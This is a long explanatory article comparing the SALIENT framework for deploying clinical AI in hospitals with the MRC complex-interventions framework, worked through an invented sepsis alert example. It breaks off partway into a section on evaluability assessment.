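# Taking clinical AI from validation to routine use: implementation frameworks compared with the MRC and IDEAL evaluation frameworks

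## What the frameworks are for and the terms they use

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and produces predictions, findings or advice used in the care of patients. Examples include programs that mark suspected bleeds on brain scans and programs that use blood tests and vital signs to estimate which patients on a ward are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. A small team can build such a program from old patient records, but bringing it into a hospital takes far more people. Engineers have to connect it to live records, clinicians have to agree who receives its output and what to do about it, and somebody has to find out whether patients fare better and keep checking for as long as the software runs.

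Researchers have written staged plans for taking clinical AI from validation to routine use, most of them since 2019. Hospitals can also use older plans that methodologists wrote for health interventions in general or for new surgical operations. The plans differ in purpose, and some of the confusion about them arises because different groups use words such as "framework" and "evaluation" to mean different things.

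### Papers, devices and tools in use

*Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospitals and clinics put just 45 AI decision-support systems into practice over ten years, while researchers published more than 15,000 papers on AI in healthcare in 2020 alone. People often start from this contrast when they argue for such plans.

For *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care Practice*, Sharma, Savage and colleagues (2022) went through 9,218 records and kept 45 articles, published between December 2011 and February 2022, that described AI in actual practice. They deliberately left out feasibility and validation studies. The number of articles is not the number of systems in use, because one article describes a project that failed at a large German hospital, another covers three separate tools in Vienna, and hospitals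 that adopted a tool but published nothing are not counted. The figure shows how seldom researchers had written about AI in use by early 2022, and it is a poor guide to how many hospitals were using it.

Both numbers have since grown. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the literature of 2024, found 28,180 articles from that year in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, though a classifier rated only 1,693 of them as mature. The usual count of tools is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the list had 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614.

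That is a count of products that companies may sell, and some of them may not be in use in any hospital. The FDA also describes the list as not exhaustive. The only figures on actual use come from surveys. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic health record, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In 2026, 75% of US health systems ran at least one AI application, up from 59% the year before, according to a poll covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). A market research firm ran that poll with executives from only 120 systems, and an "AI application" in such a survey need not affect clinical decisions. Even if these figures are too high, AI is already in use outside the laboratory.

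The evidence has lagged. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an analysis of all 1,016 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024, which found that 2.4% of the devices with any clinical study had data from a randomised trial. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found that 38 had tested the software only on past records, and that 32 reported technical performance but nothing on workflow or uptake. Prospective trials are becoming more common, at least in imaging, where Stanford HAI counted 536 papers reporting them in 2025, up from 417 in 2024. Still, a hospital that buys a tool today will often have to produce much of the evidence that the tool works there, and it needs a plan for doing so.

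### Four kinds of document

An implementation framework is a plan for bringing an intervention into routine care, meaning normal continuous operation outside any study. It sets out the stages, tasks and responsibilities involved. SALIENT is the main example for hospital AI. A team in Queensland, Australia, published it in 2023. They combined a 1994 scheme for medical computing projects with current reporting guidelines and the contents of 20 earlier frameworks.

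An evaluation framework sets out the questions and study designs used to learn whether, how and for whom an intervention works. The UK Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of research, published the current version of its framework in 2021. It covers complex interventions, whose effects depend on several interacting parts, on the people who deliver them and on the setting. Surgeons and research methodologists published IDEAL in 2009 and updated it in 2019. They created it because a new operation keeps changing while surgeons learn it, which makes it hard to evaluate with the methods of a drug trial.

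"Evaluation framework" has another meaning in implementation science, the study of how research findings get into practice. Nilsen (2015), in *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks*, reserves the term for frameworks that measure how well an implementation went. One example is RE-AIM, which stands for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. A hospital could score well on most of these measures with an alert that every ward adopted but that saved no lives. The MRC framework and IDEAL are for evaluating the intervention itself.

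A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a published study must state. Authors use TRIPOD for studies that develop or validate a prediction model, DECIDE-AI for the first small-scale live use of an AI tool, and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. One TRIPOD item requires authors to describe how they handled missing data. A team that excluded every patient without a blood test meets this requirement by reporting the exclusion, even if it was a bad decision. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) state in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, the DECIDE-AI paper, that their 27 items do not prescribe a study design. A complete checklist also does not show whether a hospital should adopt the tool.

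Regulation is law that governs what a company may put on the market. In the United States, the FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress excluded some decision support from that definition, including certain software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can independently review. Moderate-risk devices usually go through the 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Mesko counts 1,553 of the 1,614 listed devices as having come that way, generally with no new clinical trial. Clearance therefore means that a product may lawfully be sold for a stated use, but it doesn't establish whether the product suits a particular hospital's patients, staffing and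 record system. Jacob (2025), in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, cites a finding that nearly half of the AI devices authorised by the FDA lacked clinical validation data.

### Stages and factors

Nilsen calls some implementation frameworks process models, which set out the steps by which research turns into practice. He calls others determinant frameworks, which list the types of factor ("determinants") that act as barriers to implementation or enablers of it. A process model for a sepsis alert would put a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but the treating clinicians cannot see its output, before the first live use. With a determinant framework, the hospital would consider whether ward nurses already have too many alarms, who pays for the extra blood tests, and whether senior doctors trust the score.

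Nilsen argues that determinants are mostly too generic to give much practical help in carrying out the work, and the frameworks built from them have no explicit order in time. Process models mention barriers without organising them systematically. They also present an ideal in which one step neatly follows another, although most of their developers concede that real projects do not go like that. Neither kind explains why change happens, and Nilsen compares both to checklists.

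Frameworks for clinical AI also divide into process models and determinant frameworks. Van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed 20 of them, ten of which were general rather than tied to one specialty or to a single concern such as ethics. Five of the ten were process models, with three to seven stages, and five were determinant frameworks, with three to seven themes. The exact number of stages is not very informative, because authors divide the same process differently. Frameworks are also not always easy to classify. *Implementation of diabetes prevention programs into clinical practice and community settings*, a 2025 review that used Nilsen's categories, classified the MRC evaluation framework as a process model.

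*Implementation research in Primary Care (Part 2)*, published in 2026, reports that there are more than 100 frameworks for implementation research. But Sharma and colleagues found that the teams in their 45 articles rarely used any framework.

### The drug phases

Several frameworks are modelled on drug development, which van der Vegt and colleagues present as the kind of step-by-step process that hospitals lack for AI. After laboratory and animal studies, a company gives the drug to a small number of people in phase 1, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose is safe. In phase 2, a larger group of patients with the disease takes the drug, which provides the first evidence of benefit and more information about side effects. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random, and regulators base their decision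 mainly on those results. Phase 4 monitors the drug once it is on sale to detect harms that were too rare or too slow to appear earlier.

Vasey and colleagues compare AI evaluation to drug trials and recommend checking performance and safety at small scale, as in phases 1 and 2, before testing effectiveness at large scale, as in phase 3. The comparison is imperfect because a drug's molecule stays the same across phases, whereas developers may release several versions of an AI tool over the same period. The tool's effect also varies with the clinician who reads its output. A further difference is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Vasey and colleagues warn that even small shifts can change performance markedly and expose patients to unexpected harm.

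### An invented sepsis alert

The accuracy measures are easiest to see in numbers. Take an invented hospital with 20,000 adult admissions a year, of whom 5%, or 1,000 patients, have sepsis. Its data scientists have built an equally invented alert that reads each patient's record, computes a risk score and fires when the score passes a set threshold. On past data the alert had 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. If it performed the same way for a year of live admissions, firing at most once per patient, the result would be this:

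| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 2,850 | 3,650 |
| No alert | 200 | 16,150 | 16,350 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 800 of 1,000. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 16,150 of 19,000. Clinicians on the ward see only the alerts, and want to know how often an alert is right. This is the positive predictive value, here 800 true alerts out of 3,650, or about 22%. Staff would answer ten alerts a day, and nearly four in five would be false.

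The positive predictive value is low because sepsis is uncommon. There are 19 patients without sepsis for every one who has it, so wrongly flagging 15% of those without it produces more alerts than correctly flagging 80% of those with it. The positive predictive value therefore varies between hospitals even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a hospital of the same size where 2% of admissions had sepsis, the same alert would catch 320 of 400 cases and raise 2,940 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 10%. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is misleading here because the alert scores just under 85%, while one that never fired would score 95%.

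Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the alert catches more of the 1,000 cases but gives more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Developers like to report the AUC because it is a single number that does not depend on how common the disease is. For the same reason, a ward manager cannot use it to work out the number of alerts per shift.

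None of these measures takes account of timing or treatment. An alert that fires an hour after the doctor has started antibiotics still counts among the 800. Jacob notes that sensitivity and specificity miss effects on clinical decisions, workflow and patient outcomes. This is particularly relevant to sepsis, where the purpose of an alert is to get treatment started sooner.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk of sepsis turn out to have it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the invented alert fires at a predicted risk of 10%, and a change in how the laboratory records its results makes the model halve every score. The order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but the alert no longer fires for patients whose scores used to be between 10%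 and 20%.

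## The SALIENT framework for implementing AI in hospitals

SALIENT, the "staged clinical AI implementation" framework, is a plan for turning a model that works on past data into a tool that works on a ward. It links building each part, such as the live data feed or the screen clinicians see, to the studies that test it.

### How the team built it

Van der Vegt and colleagues started from three reporting guidelines, TRIPOD, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI. Together, the items in these checklists imply most of the work in a careful project, since a team that has to report how it trained staff must first have trained them. But the checklists do not put the work in order, so the researchers looked for an older framework that did. Determinant frameworks did not help because they have no stages. Most process models had stages that did not match the guidelines and could not be changed without rewriting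 the models.

The exception was a 1994 scheme by Stead and colleagues for medical informatics, the use of computing to handle medical information. Yen and Bakken (2012), in *Review of health information technology usability study methodologies*, credit it as the first to link the steps of building such a system to levels of evaluation. Developers can test a single component at the bench, but nobody can measure an effect on patients until the whole system is working in a clinic. Stead's group named five levels, and van der Vegt and colleagues matched each to a type of AI study.

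They then turned guideline items into tasks. For example, the TRIPOD item on missing data became the task "define and handle missing data", which they assigned to the data pipeline at the stages that use TRIPOD. One author did this for every item, a second repeated it using the first author's draft list, and the two agreed on a final set. They merged similar tasks. Where a stage clearly needed a task that its own guideline did not mention, they copied the task from another stage.

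To find out what this provisional version lacked, the team searched five databases up to November 2022 for frameworks on bringing AI into clinical practice. From 4,333 abstracts they kept 20 papers, the oldest from 2019, and broke them down into 247 stages, themes and sub-elements. The provisional framework fully covered 92 of these (37%), partly covered 98 (40%) and did not cover the other 57 (23%).

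Many of the missing elements concerned the hospital as an organisation, such as governance, law, ethics and winning over staff. Trial reports need not state who had the authority to switch the tool on, for example. The team added five themes of this kind and 16 tasks, including searching for an existing model before building one, analysing costs and benefits, validating the model externally (on patients from another place or period), and tracking data shift and model quality during use.

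### Stages, components and elements

SALIENT is a grid. Five stages run across the top, and seven elements, lettered A to G, run down the side. Inside the grid are four components, the things that somebody has to build:

- the AI model itself;
- the data pipeline, which collects each patient's data, cleans it and delivers it to the model;
- the human-computer interface, meaning the screen, pager message or other channel through which clinicians get the output;
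- the clinical workflow, meaning who receives the output, what they do about it and how that changes existing care.

The stages differ in how many of the components have to be working together.

| Stage | Stead's level | Guideline | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Definition | Definition | None | Nothing yet |
| II. Retrospective study | Laboratory, bench | TRIPOD | AI model on stored data |
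| III. Silent trial | Laboratory, field | TRIPOD | AI model and live data pipeline |
| IV. Pilot | Remoter field, validity | DECIDE-AI | Model, pipeline, interface and workflow |
| V. Large trial or rollout | Remoter field, efficacy | CONSORT-AI | Updated versions of all four |

At stage I, the team in the invented hospital would write down the problem and the intended use of its sepsis alert. This includes deciding whether the alert is for patients who arrive with sepsis, those who develop it on the ward, or both. The team would also check that the hospital has the computing hardware and plan how to judge success.

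Stage II uses stored data, and the invented alert's 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity are stage II results. In the silent trial at stage III, engineers connect the model to a live data pipeline, producing what Van der Vegt and colleagues call the first version of the "technical system". At stage IV, engineers add the interface and the hospital adds the workflow, which makes the first complete "clinical solution". Staff now respond to real alerts, so the authors also place clinical risk assessment and usability testing at this stage. The whole solution then goes through another round of changes before stage V.

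The stages overlap more in practice than in the table. Interface design begins well before stage IV, and some hospitals also used their silent trials of sepsis models to try out the interface and workflow.

Stage V covers both a large trial and a general rollout, although a hospital runs a comparative trial to find out whether a tool improves care and normally rolls one out on the assumption that it does. CONSORT-AI is the guideline for this stage, but a hospital that expanded a tool directly from its pilot to every ward, with no comparison group, would also be at stage V.

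Elements A to E come from Stead. Element A is specification, and B is developing the four components. Each component goes through design, then development and testing, then updating. C is combining the components into a system, D is integrating that system into the clinical environment, and E is routine use. The tasks under E all involve evaluation and monitoring, such as recording errors, harms, biases and differences from the previous stage, and most start long before routine use.

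The team added elements F and G after reviewing the 20 frameworks. Element F, organisation engagement, covers governance and change management, including the involvement of patients, managers, ethicists and lawyers alongside clinicians and data scientists. Element G covers the policy domains of regulation and law, ethics, and quality and safety. Both elements need attention at every stage.

### One task, moved from stage V to stage III

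Real-time data capture shows how the grid works and how much judgement went into it. CONSORT-AI has an item on how the investigators integrated the AI into the trial setting. Van der Vegt and colleagues derived a task from this item, which was to develop the capability to capture and transform data in real time. They first placed the task in stage V, where CONSORT-AI belongs. Silent trials and pilots also run on live patient data, so they copied the task back to stages III and IV, although they had found no item about live capture in TRIPOD or DECIDE-AI. A hospital that relied only on the guideline for its next study would have learned of this task too late.

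Building the live data pipeline is a big job. In the past data used to test the hypothetical alert, each blood result might be listed with the time when a nurse took the sample. On a live ward, the result arrives only when the laboratory releases it, and a nurse may enter blood pressures at the end of a round instead of at the bedside. The pipeline has to pick up each value as it appears, discard impossible ones, deal with gaps and pass the data to the model, repeatedly for every patient. If some of the 80% sensitivity came from values that would not yet have been in the record, the live alert will fire later than it did on past data, or not at all.

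Van der Vegt, Campbell and Zuccon (2024), in *Why clinical artificial intelligence is (almost) non-existent in Australian hospitals*, regard the step from retrospective study to silent trial as the main practical obstacle in Australia. A retrospective study needs little more than an approved dataset, which is one reason most AI research stops there. A silent trial needs live access to identifiable records, software that runs the model and stores its output, a way to establish which patients had the condition, and results that an auditor could check weeks or months later.

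As far as they knew, no Australian hospital had a standing system for this, though individual projects had built their own, including an unpublished sepsis trial in New South Wales. They want public money from outside hospital budgets to pay for shared infrastructure. Their article argues for funding and covers only Australia in early 2024, when many public hospitals there had acquired electronic records only in the previous decade. American hospitals were further ahead.

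Stage III also has the weakest support from the guidelines. Van der Vegt and colleagues used TRIPOD for both the retrospective study and the silent trial, and they mostly copied the tasks specific to a silent trial into stage III.

### The sepsis review

The team tested SALIENT by checking whether it covered everything that had helped or hindered real projects. For the first test, van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, searched for studies of sepsis models that ran on live or nearly live data in adult hospitals. They found 12 papers, then followed citations to earlier and later papers on the same models to trace each model from development into use. This gave them 30 papers on eight models, seven American and one Brazilian.

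From these papers they extracted 14 barriers, 26 enablers (anything that aided implementation) and 22 decision points (choices that at least two studies had made differently). Van der Vegt was able to assign all 62 items to a stage and to a component or element, and Scott checked the assignments.

The most common barriers were clinicians' distrust of the model, alert fatigue, and the dismissal of alerts for patients who did not look ill. Several groups struggled with the timing of alerts. Doctors who received an alert too early saw no signs of sepsis and did not know what to do, while late alerts came after treatment had started, as happened with up to half of the alerted patients in one study. The groups also disagreed about who should receive alerts. Some used dedicated staff, which reduced the load on ward clinicians, and one group found that sending alerts directly to the treating clinicians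 was easier to extend to small sites and other conditions.

Eight of the 14 barriers and 14 of the 26 enablers fell under implementation, change management and adoption, which is part of element F. That element was not in the provisional framework, so a version built only from reporting guidelines would not have covered what the hospitals reported most.

All nine papers in the review that reported deaths found a fall with the model in use, and the fall was statistically significant in five. Most compared the period before the model with the period after it, and hospitals often introduced the model together with training in recognising and treating sepsis. Only two of the studies adjusted for differences between the patients in the two periods. The review rated the risk of bias as at least moderate for every group it assessed, and concluded that nobody had shown a causal link. It also cites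 a pooled analysis of 55 programmes to improve sepsis care, which found 34% lower mortality overall even though 43 of the programmes had no digital screening or alert tool.

Most studies of models in live use did not report how accurate the model was there. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. At the Mayo Clinic, specificity fell from 96% to 80%, so the share of patients without sepsis who set off a false alert rose from 4% to 20%. In the invented hospital, the same 16-point drop, from 85% to 69%, would raise the number of false alerts from 2,850 to 5,890 a year. The model would still catch the same 800 patients, but only 12% of its alerts would be correct.

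### The deterioration review

Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise with models that predict which ward patients are about to become dangerously ill. They found 37 papers, published up to early 2023, on 14 models, and identified 24 barriers, 40 enablers and 14 "uncertainties" (their new name for decision points). All of these again fitted into the framework.

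Data problems were more prominent this time. Seven groups reported gaps and errors in electronic records, four reported late data entry, and three had no infrastructure for a live feed. Another three found that the data available in live use differed in major ways from the data used to build the model. The copied-back pipeline task is meant to reveal these problems earlier.

This review also contains the strongest argument for running a silent trial. Four studies reported a model's performance both on past data and in silent running, and in all four it got worse on at least one of the main measures. One American model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Four studies is a small number, but a silent trial lets a hospital discover such a drop before any patient's care depends on the model.

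The evidence on patient outcomes is again limited. Five groups reported hospital mortality, which fell in four of them, significantly in one. In that study, mortality also fell among patients the model had not flagged, so training, new routines or extra attention during the study may account for some or all of the improvement.

Van der Vegt and colleagues write in their abstract that running both silent and pilot trials was associated with lower mortality, but the evidence for this is weak. All four groups with lower mortality had run small live trials, but a group can't measure its model's effect on deaths without using it live, so the association partly reflects which groups could measure that effect. Three of the four had run silent evaluations, about the same proportion as among all 14 groups (71%). The fifth group, whose model had an AUC of 0.94 on past data, also used it live, and its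 hospital mortality rose, though not significantly.

### How much the two reviews prove

The same six people wrote the paper that derived SALIENT and the sepsis review that tested it, and the two papers came out a week apart. Four of them also worked on the deterioration review. This overlap need not have biased them, but sorting items into the framework depended on their judgment. In the sepsis review, a colleague checked van der Vegt's choices instead of sorting the items independently. The team did not report inter-rater agreement.

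A more specific problem with the sepsis test is that it reused a paper from the framework's development. Sendak and colleagues' 2020 account of how Duke University put its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, into use was one of the 20 papers that the team used to complete the framework, and it is also one of the 30 in the sepsis review. Duke's papers reported more barriers and more enablers than any other group's. Because Duke's experience helped complete the framework, it is unsurprising that the framework could accommodate it.

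All the projects predate SALIENT, so the reviews can only test in retrospect whether the framework covers the problems those projects met. This check is useful, since a framework with no place for alert fatigue would be a poor one. But categories such as "implementation, change management and adoption" are so broad that almost any hospital problem would seem to fit, so the test was unlikely to reveal a gap. A harder test would follow hospitals that plan with SALIENT from stage I and others that plan as they usually do, and compare how many problems each group discovers late.

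The literature on deployed models also favours projects that made progress. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*, a separate review of hospital case studies up to April 2022, included only successful projects, partly because few failures had been published. Van der Vegt and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have affected their reviews too. None of these reviews would include a barrier that ended a project before anyone wrote about it.

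In the sepsis review, van der Vegt and colleagues say that the stages are "both necessary and sufficient" for implementing a sepsis model. Their own data don't support "necessary". Three of the eight groups ran silent trials and two others ran pilots, but no group reported both. The review shows that each stage was used by at least one group, but several hospitals evidently got a model onto the wards while skipping at least one stage. It has no comparison that could show whether skipping a stage was unwise.

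An independent trial of the framework would help more than a third review by its developers. Orion Health, which sells health software, cites SALIENT in *balancing innovation and safety a roadmap for clinical ai integration*, but a citation does not show that the framework has been used on a project. Research on implementing AI decision support has focused more on stakeholders' views than on evaluating implementation. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 survey of 31 recent papers, counted 22 on stakeholders' views, four that proposed new theories, frameworks or models, and three that evaluated whether implementation was feasible.

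### What SALIENT leaves out

SALIENT was written for hospitals, with AI defined as programs that learn from data and make predictions. Its developers excluded frameworks that dealt solely with imaging. In response to doubts about its reach, they point out that about 90% of the barriers and enablers in each review were not specific to the condition, which suggests that the framework would suit other tools. That is plausible for other alerts, but sepsis and deterioration models are similar, since both use an adult inpatient's electronic record to compute a risk and alert somebody. A program that drafts discharge letters has no alert threshold and no single outcome to predict, so many of the SALIENT tasks that come from TRIPOD would need rethinking before a hospital could apply them to it.

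SALIENT also has no progression criteria, which are results fixed in advance that decide whether to go on, repeat a stage, go back or stop. Van der Vegt and colleagues admired the drug development process for its "transparent evaluation gateways", and van der Vegt, Campbell and Zuccon describe stage II as the point at which the AI has to meet minimum performance requirements, but the framework does not set those requirements. The invented hospital could complete every task of its silent trial, learn that only 12% of alerts are right instead of the expected 22%, and have no guidance from SALIENT on whether to proceed. The governance theme covers who decides on readiness, but it has no standard for the decision.

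SALIENT could have included a task before each stage for each hospital to set its own pass mark. A universal pass mark would arguably be arbitrary. In the deterioration review, nearly all groups set their alert thresholds by the workload that staff could manage, and their sensitivities ranged from 25% to 63% and their positive predictive values from 10% to 40%, so no single figure would have suited them all. The closest task in SALIENT is the stage I task of planning how to evaluate the success of the implementation.

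Van der Vegt and colleagues say that a general-purpose framework cannot give much detail on particular applications, and that SALIENT needs further validation on real projects. They refer readers to other papers for regulation, ethics and governance, since the rules vary between jurisdictions. By 2024 the lead author was describing SALIENT as a possible "starting place" for establishing that a tool has had enough testing, a more modest claim than "necessary and sufficient".

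In the deterioration review, van der Vegt and colleagues add that SALIENT leaves out maintenance and decommissioning. The framework does include some of both. Each component has an update task, another task tracks data shift, and the quality and safety theme mentions retiring models that have become unreliable. But the last stage is the large trial or rollout, so a hospital in its fourth year of using a sepsis alert has a few monitoring tasks to follow and no stage that covers its situation.

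## The MRC framework for complex interventions

SALIENT has tasks for every stage but no rule for deciding whether a result is good enough to move to the next stage. This kind of decision is central to the MRC framework, which covers all kinds of health interventions, from new operations to changes in welfare policy.

### From 2000 to 2021

The MRC published its first framework in 2000 for researchers planning randomised trials. It set out sequential stages in which a team first showed that an intervention worked under tightly controlled conditions, then tested it in more realistic ones. The MRC revised the guidance in 2006 and, just over a decade later, commissioned a new version jointly with the National Institute for Health Research, another British public funder.

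*A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) summarises the 2021 MRC framework, and their full report, *Framework for the development and evaluation of complex interventions* (2021), explains how they developed it. They first listed faults in the 2006 guidance, including its focus on effectiveness, its treatment of the randomised trial as the gold standard and its neglect of how interventions work. They then held a workshop with 36 experts in 2018 and published a draft for comment in 2019.

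The experts disagreed about the purpose of an evaluation. Some wanted to drop effect sizes and treat a better theory as a sufficient result. Others insisted that an evaluation must answer "does it work?", and warned that researchers who did not name a main outcome in advance could pick whichever one improved most. Both groups agreed that knowing whether an intervention works is not enough by itself.

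The 2021 version is a compromise that leans towards the reformers. Earlier editions treated an unbiased estimate of effect as the main goal. Skivington and colleagues give priority to evidence that is useful to decision makers, and accept that this often means a less certain answer to a broader question. They present the other methods as additions to the randomised trial, which they still consider the best design for many questions.

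This change suits clinical AI poorly. The hospitals in the SALIENT team's sepsis review had learned much about alert fatigue, staffing and trust, but could not tell whether their models had saved any lives. Few AI devices have any data from randomised trials. A hospital that took the 2021 text as permission to skip an unbiased estimate of effect would add to a kind of evidence that is already plentiful.

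### Phases and core elements

The framework has four phases. In the first, a team either develops an intervention or identifies an existing one, as a hospital does when it buys a sepsis alert from a software company. The hospital still has to work out how the alert is supposed to help, because its designers may never have written this down. Researchers who examined documents from the English diabetes prevention programme and four of its providers found no explicit theory or diagram of how the programme was meant to work, so the reasons for its components were unclear.

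In the feasibility phase, the team checks whether staff can deliver the intervention and whether the planned study can be carried out. The evaluation phase assesses the intervention with whatever method suits the question. In the implementation phase, deliberate efforts are made to spread an intervention that has passed its tests, and researchers can look for harms that are too rare or develop too slowly for a trial to detect.

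The phases need not run in order. If the invented hospital's alert had come as part of a record system and was already running on every ward, research could start at evaluation. After each phase, the team can go on, go back, repeat the phase or stop. Skivington and colleagues prefer repeating a phase to moving on with important questions unanswered.

Six core elements apply in every phase, and the team should return to them before moving to another.

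| Core element | General question | Question for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Context | How does the intervention interact with its setting? | Do nurses already screen for sepsis by hand? |
| Programme theory | How should it produce its effects, and under what conditions? | Why would an alert lead to earlier antibiotics? |
| Stakeholders | Whose views does the research need? | What do ward nurses, patients and laboratory staff think of it? |
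| Key uncertainties | Which unknowns matter most to the decision? | Does the alert fire before staff suspect sepsis? |
| Refinement | What may the team change, and how far? | May it move the threshold? |
| Economic considerations | What are the costs and benefits compared with the alternatives? | How much nursing time do 2,850 false alerts take? |

Context is the largest addition to the framework since 2006. The full report gives the example of a programme of nurse visits to young mothers that had improved several outcomes in American trials and one European trial. In a large British trial, nurses delivered the programme faithfully, but none of the four main outcomes improved. One explanation is that Britain already had a good health visiting service, so the programme added little. A sepsis alert could fail similarly in a hospital where nurses already check every patient. *Digital alerting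 to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, a study of four English hospital organisations, suggests that each may need its own indicators, thresholds and treatment protocols, though the alerts it studied used simple algorithms.

### Four research perspectives

Skivington and colleagues distinguish four perspectives, each with its own type of question.

An efficacy study tests whether an intervention can work in ideal conditions. For example, the invented hospital might run the alert on two well-staffed wards where research nurses answer every alert within minutes. An effectiveness study would compare the alert with usual care on ordinary wards with ordinary delays. Most real trials fall between the two.

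Researchers who take a theory-based perspective want to know what works in which circumstances, and how. They might find that the alert speeds up treatment on surgical wards, where doctors are often in the operating theatre, but makes no difference in intensive care, where somebody is always at the bedside. A hospital-wide average would not show either result.

Researchers who take a systems perspective study how the intervention and the organisation change each other. Doctors might begin to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and examine patients less often. Extra blood tests might slow the laboratory for everybody, including patients with sepsis. According to the full report, there are still few practical examples of systems approaches.

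A study can combine perspectives, usually by running a process evaluation alongside an effectiveness trial to show how staff delivered the intervention and why it did or did not work.

### The programme theory of the sepsis alert

A programme theory is a written account of how an intervention should produce its effects, and under what conditions. Teams often draw part of it as a diagram, called a logic model. *Logic Models on Health Information Technology–Related Interventions*, a 2026 review, found that 50 of 69 studies named a guideline or framework they had followed to build their logic models, but none of those guidelines or frameworks was specific to health information technology. A hospital therefore has to work out the links between an AI project and its effects largely for itself. The invented alert has four such links.

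| Link | What has to happen | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Data to alert | Staff enter signs and test results promptly, and the risk score passes the threshold | Does the alert keep its 80% sensitivity on live data, and does it fire before staff suspect sepsis? |
| Alert to response | A clinician sees the alert and examines the patient | Do staff go on responding when 78% of alerts are false? |
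| Response to treatment | The patient gets antibiotics sooner than otherwise | Is anyone free to prescribe, especially at night? |
| Treatment to outcome | Earlier treatment prevents death or organ damage | How much do a few hours gain for patients who do not yet look ill? |

The alert flags 800 of the hospital's 1,000 patients with sepsis each year. Suppose staff have already started treating half of them, and clinicians act promptly on 60% of the remaining 400 alerts. The alert then leads to earlier treatment for 240 patients. If earlier treatment lowers their risk of death by two percentage points, the alert prevents about five deaths a year. These three assumptions are invented, like the hospital, but they make it possible to compare improvements. Raising the model's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase the number treated earlier from 240 to 270, while raising the rate of prompt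 response from 60% to 90% would increase it to 360. On these figures, the hospital should improve the response before it pays for a better model.

Some evidence supports the link between response and treatment. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, a contributor's commentary, describes a five-month study of about 600 emergency patients in which notifying pharmacists shortened the time to antibiotics. The commentary credits the way the staff worked together and calls the model "merely the tool" that brought them together. It is an advocate's account, and emergency patients differ from ward patients, but it suggests that who receives the notification can matter as much as the score.

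A programme theory should also cover harm. The full report mentions "dark logic models", which are diagrams of how an intervention might cause unintended harm. The Critical Care Reviews summary of the SCREEN trial, which tested a simpler electronic sepsis alert on hospital wards, lists complications of antibiotics, unnecessary escalation of care and false positives among the harms to weigh. If the invented hospital's doctors gave antibiotics to one in ten of the 2,850 patients whom the alert wrongly flagged, 285 people a year would receive them unnecessarily, more than the 240 who would get timely treatment.

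### What the team may change, and when

Refinement means adjusting an intervention once a first version exists. Skivington and colleagues expect teams to agree at the start of each phase how far changes may go, to check that each change fits the programme theory, and to report what they changed and why. The intervention should ideally not change during an efficacy or effectiveness evaluation, because a change would make it unclear which version produced the result. Changes are welcome between phases, and in theory-based or systems studies they may be part of what researchers are studying.

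Before its pilot, the invented hospital might agree to let the team reword the alert and move the threshold, as long as sensitivity stays above 70%. Sending the alerts to a remote monitoring team instead of the ward nurse would be a bigger change, because the alert would then depend on a telephone call between strangers. The hospital would have to rewrite that link in the theory and probably repeat some feasibility work. Taking the tool to a new population or setting, such as a children's hospital, counts as adaptation, and the team may need to rethink the research more thoroughly.

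The ban on changes during a trial is a problem for software, which can go out of date before the results appear. The full report acknowledges this for digital interventions. It cites a trial design that runs several versions at once, and proposals to combine randomised trials with repeated rounds of refinement. The surgeons and methodologists who developed IDEAL faced the same problem.

With clinical AI, dataset shift can also change how the model performs, and therefore the intervention, even if the code is frozen. The limits on refinement apply only to changes that the team decides to make, so a trial of the alert would also need somebody to monitor the incoming data.

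### Deciding whether to evaluate and whether to go on

A team can carry out an evaluability assessment before paying for a study, to establish whether and how it could usefully evaluate the intervention. Researchers and stakeholders agree on the expected outcomes, the data they could collect and the possible study designs. They then advise whether an evaluation is feasible at a reasonable cost, and by what method.

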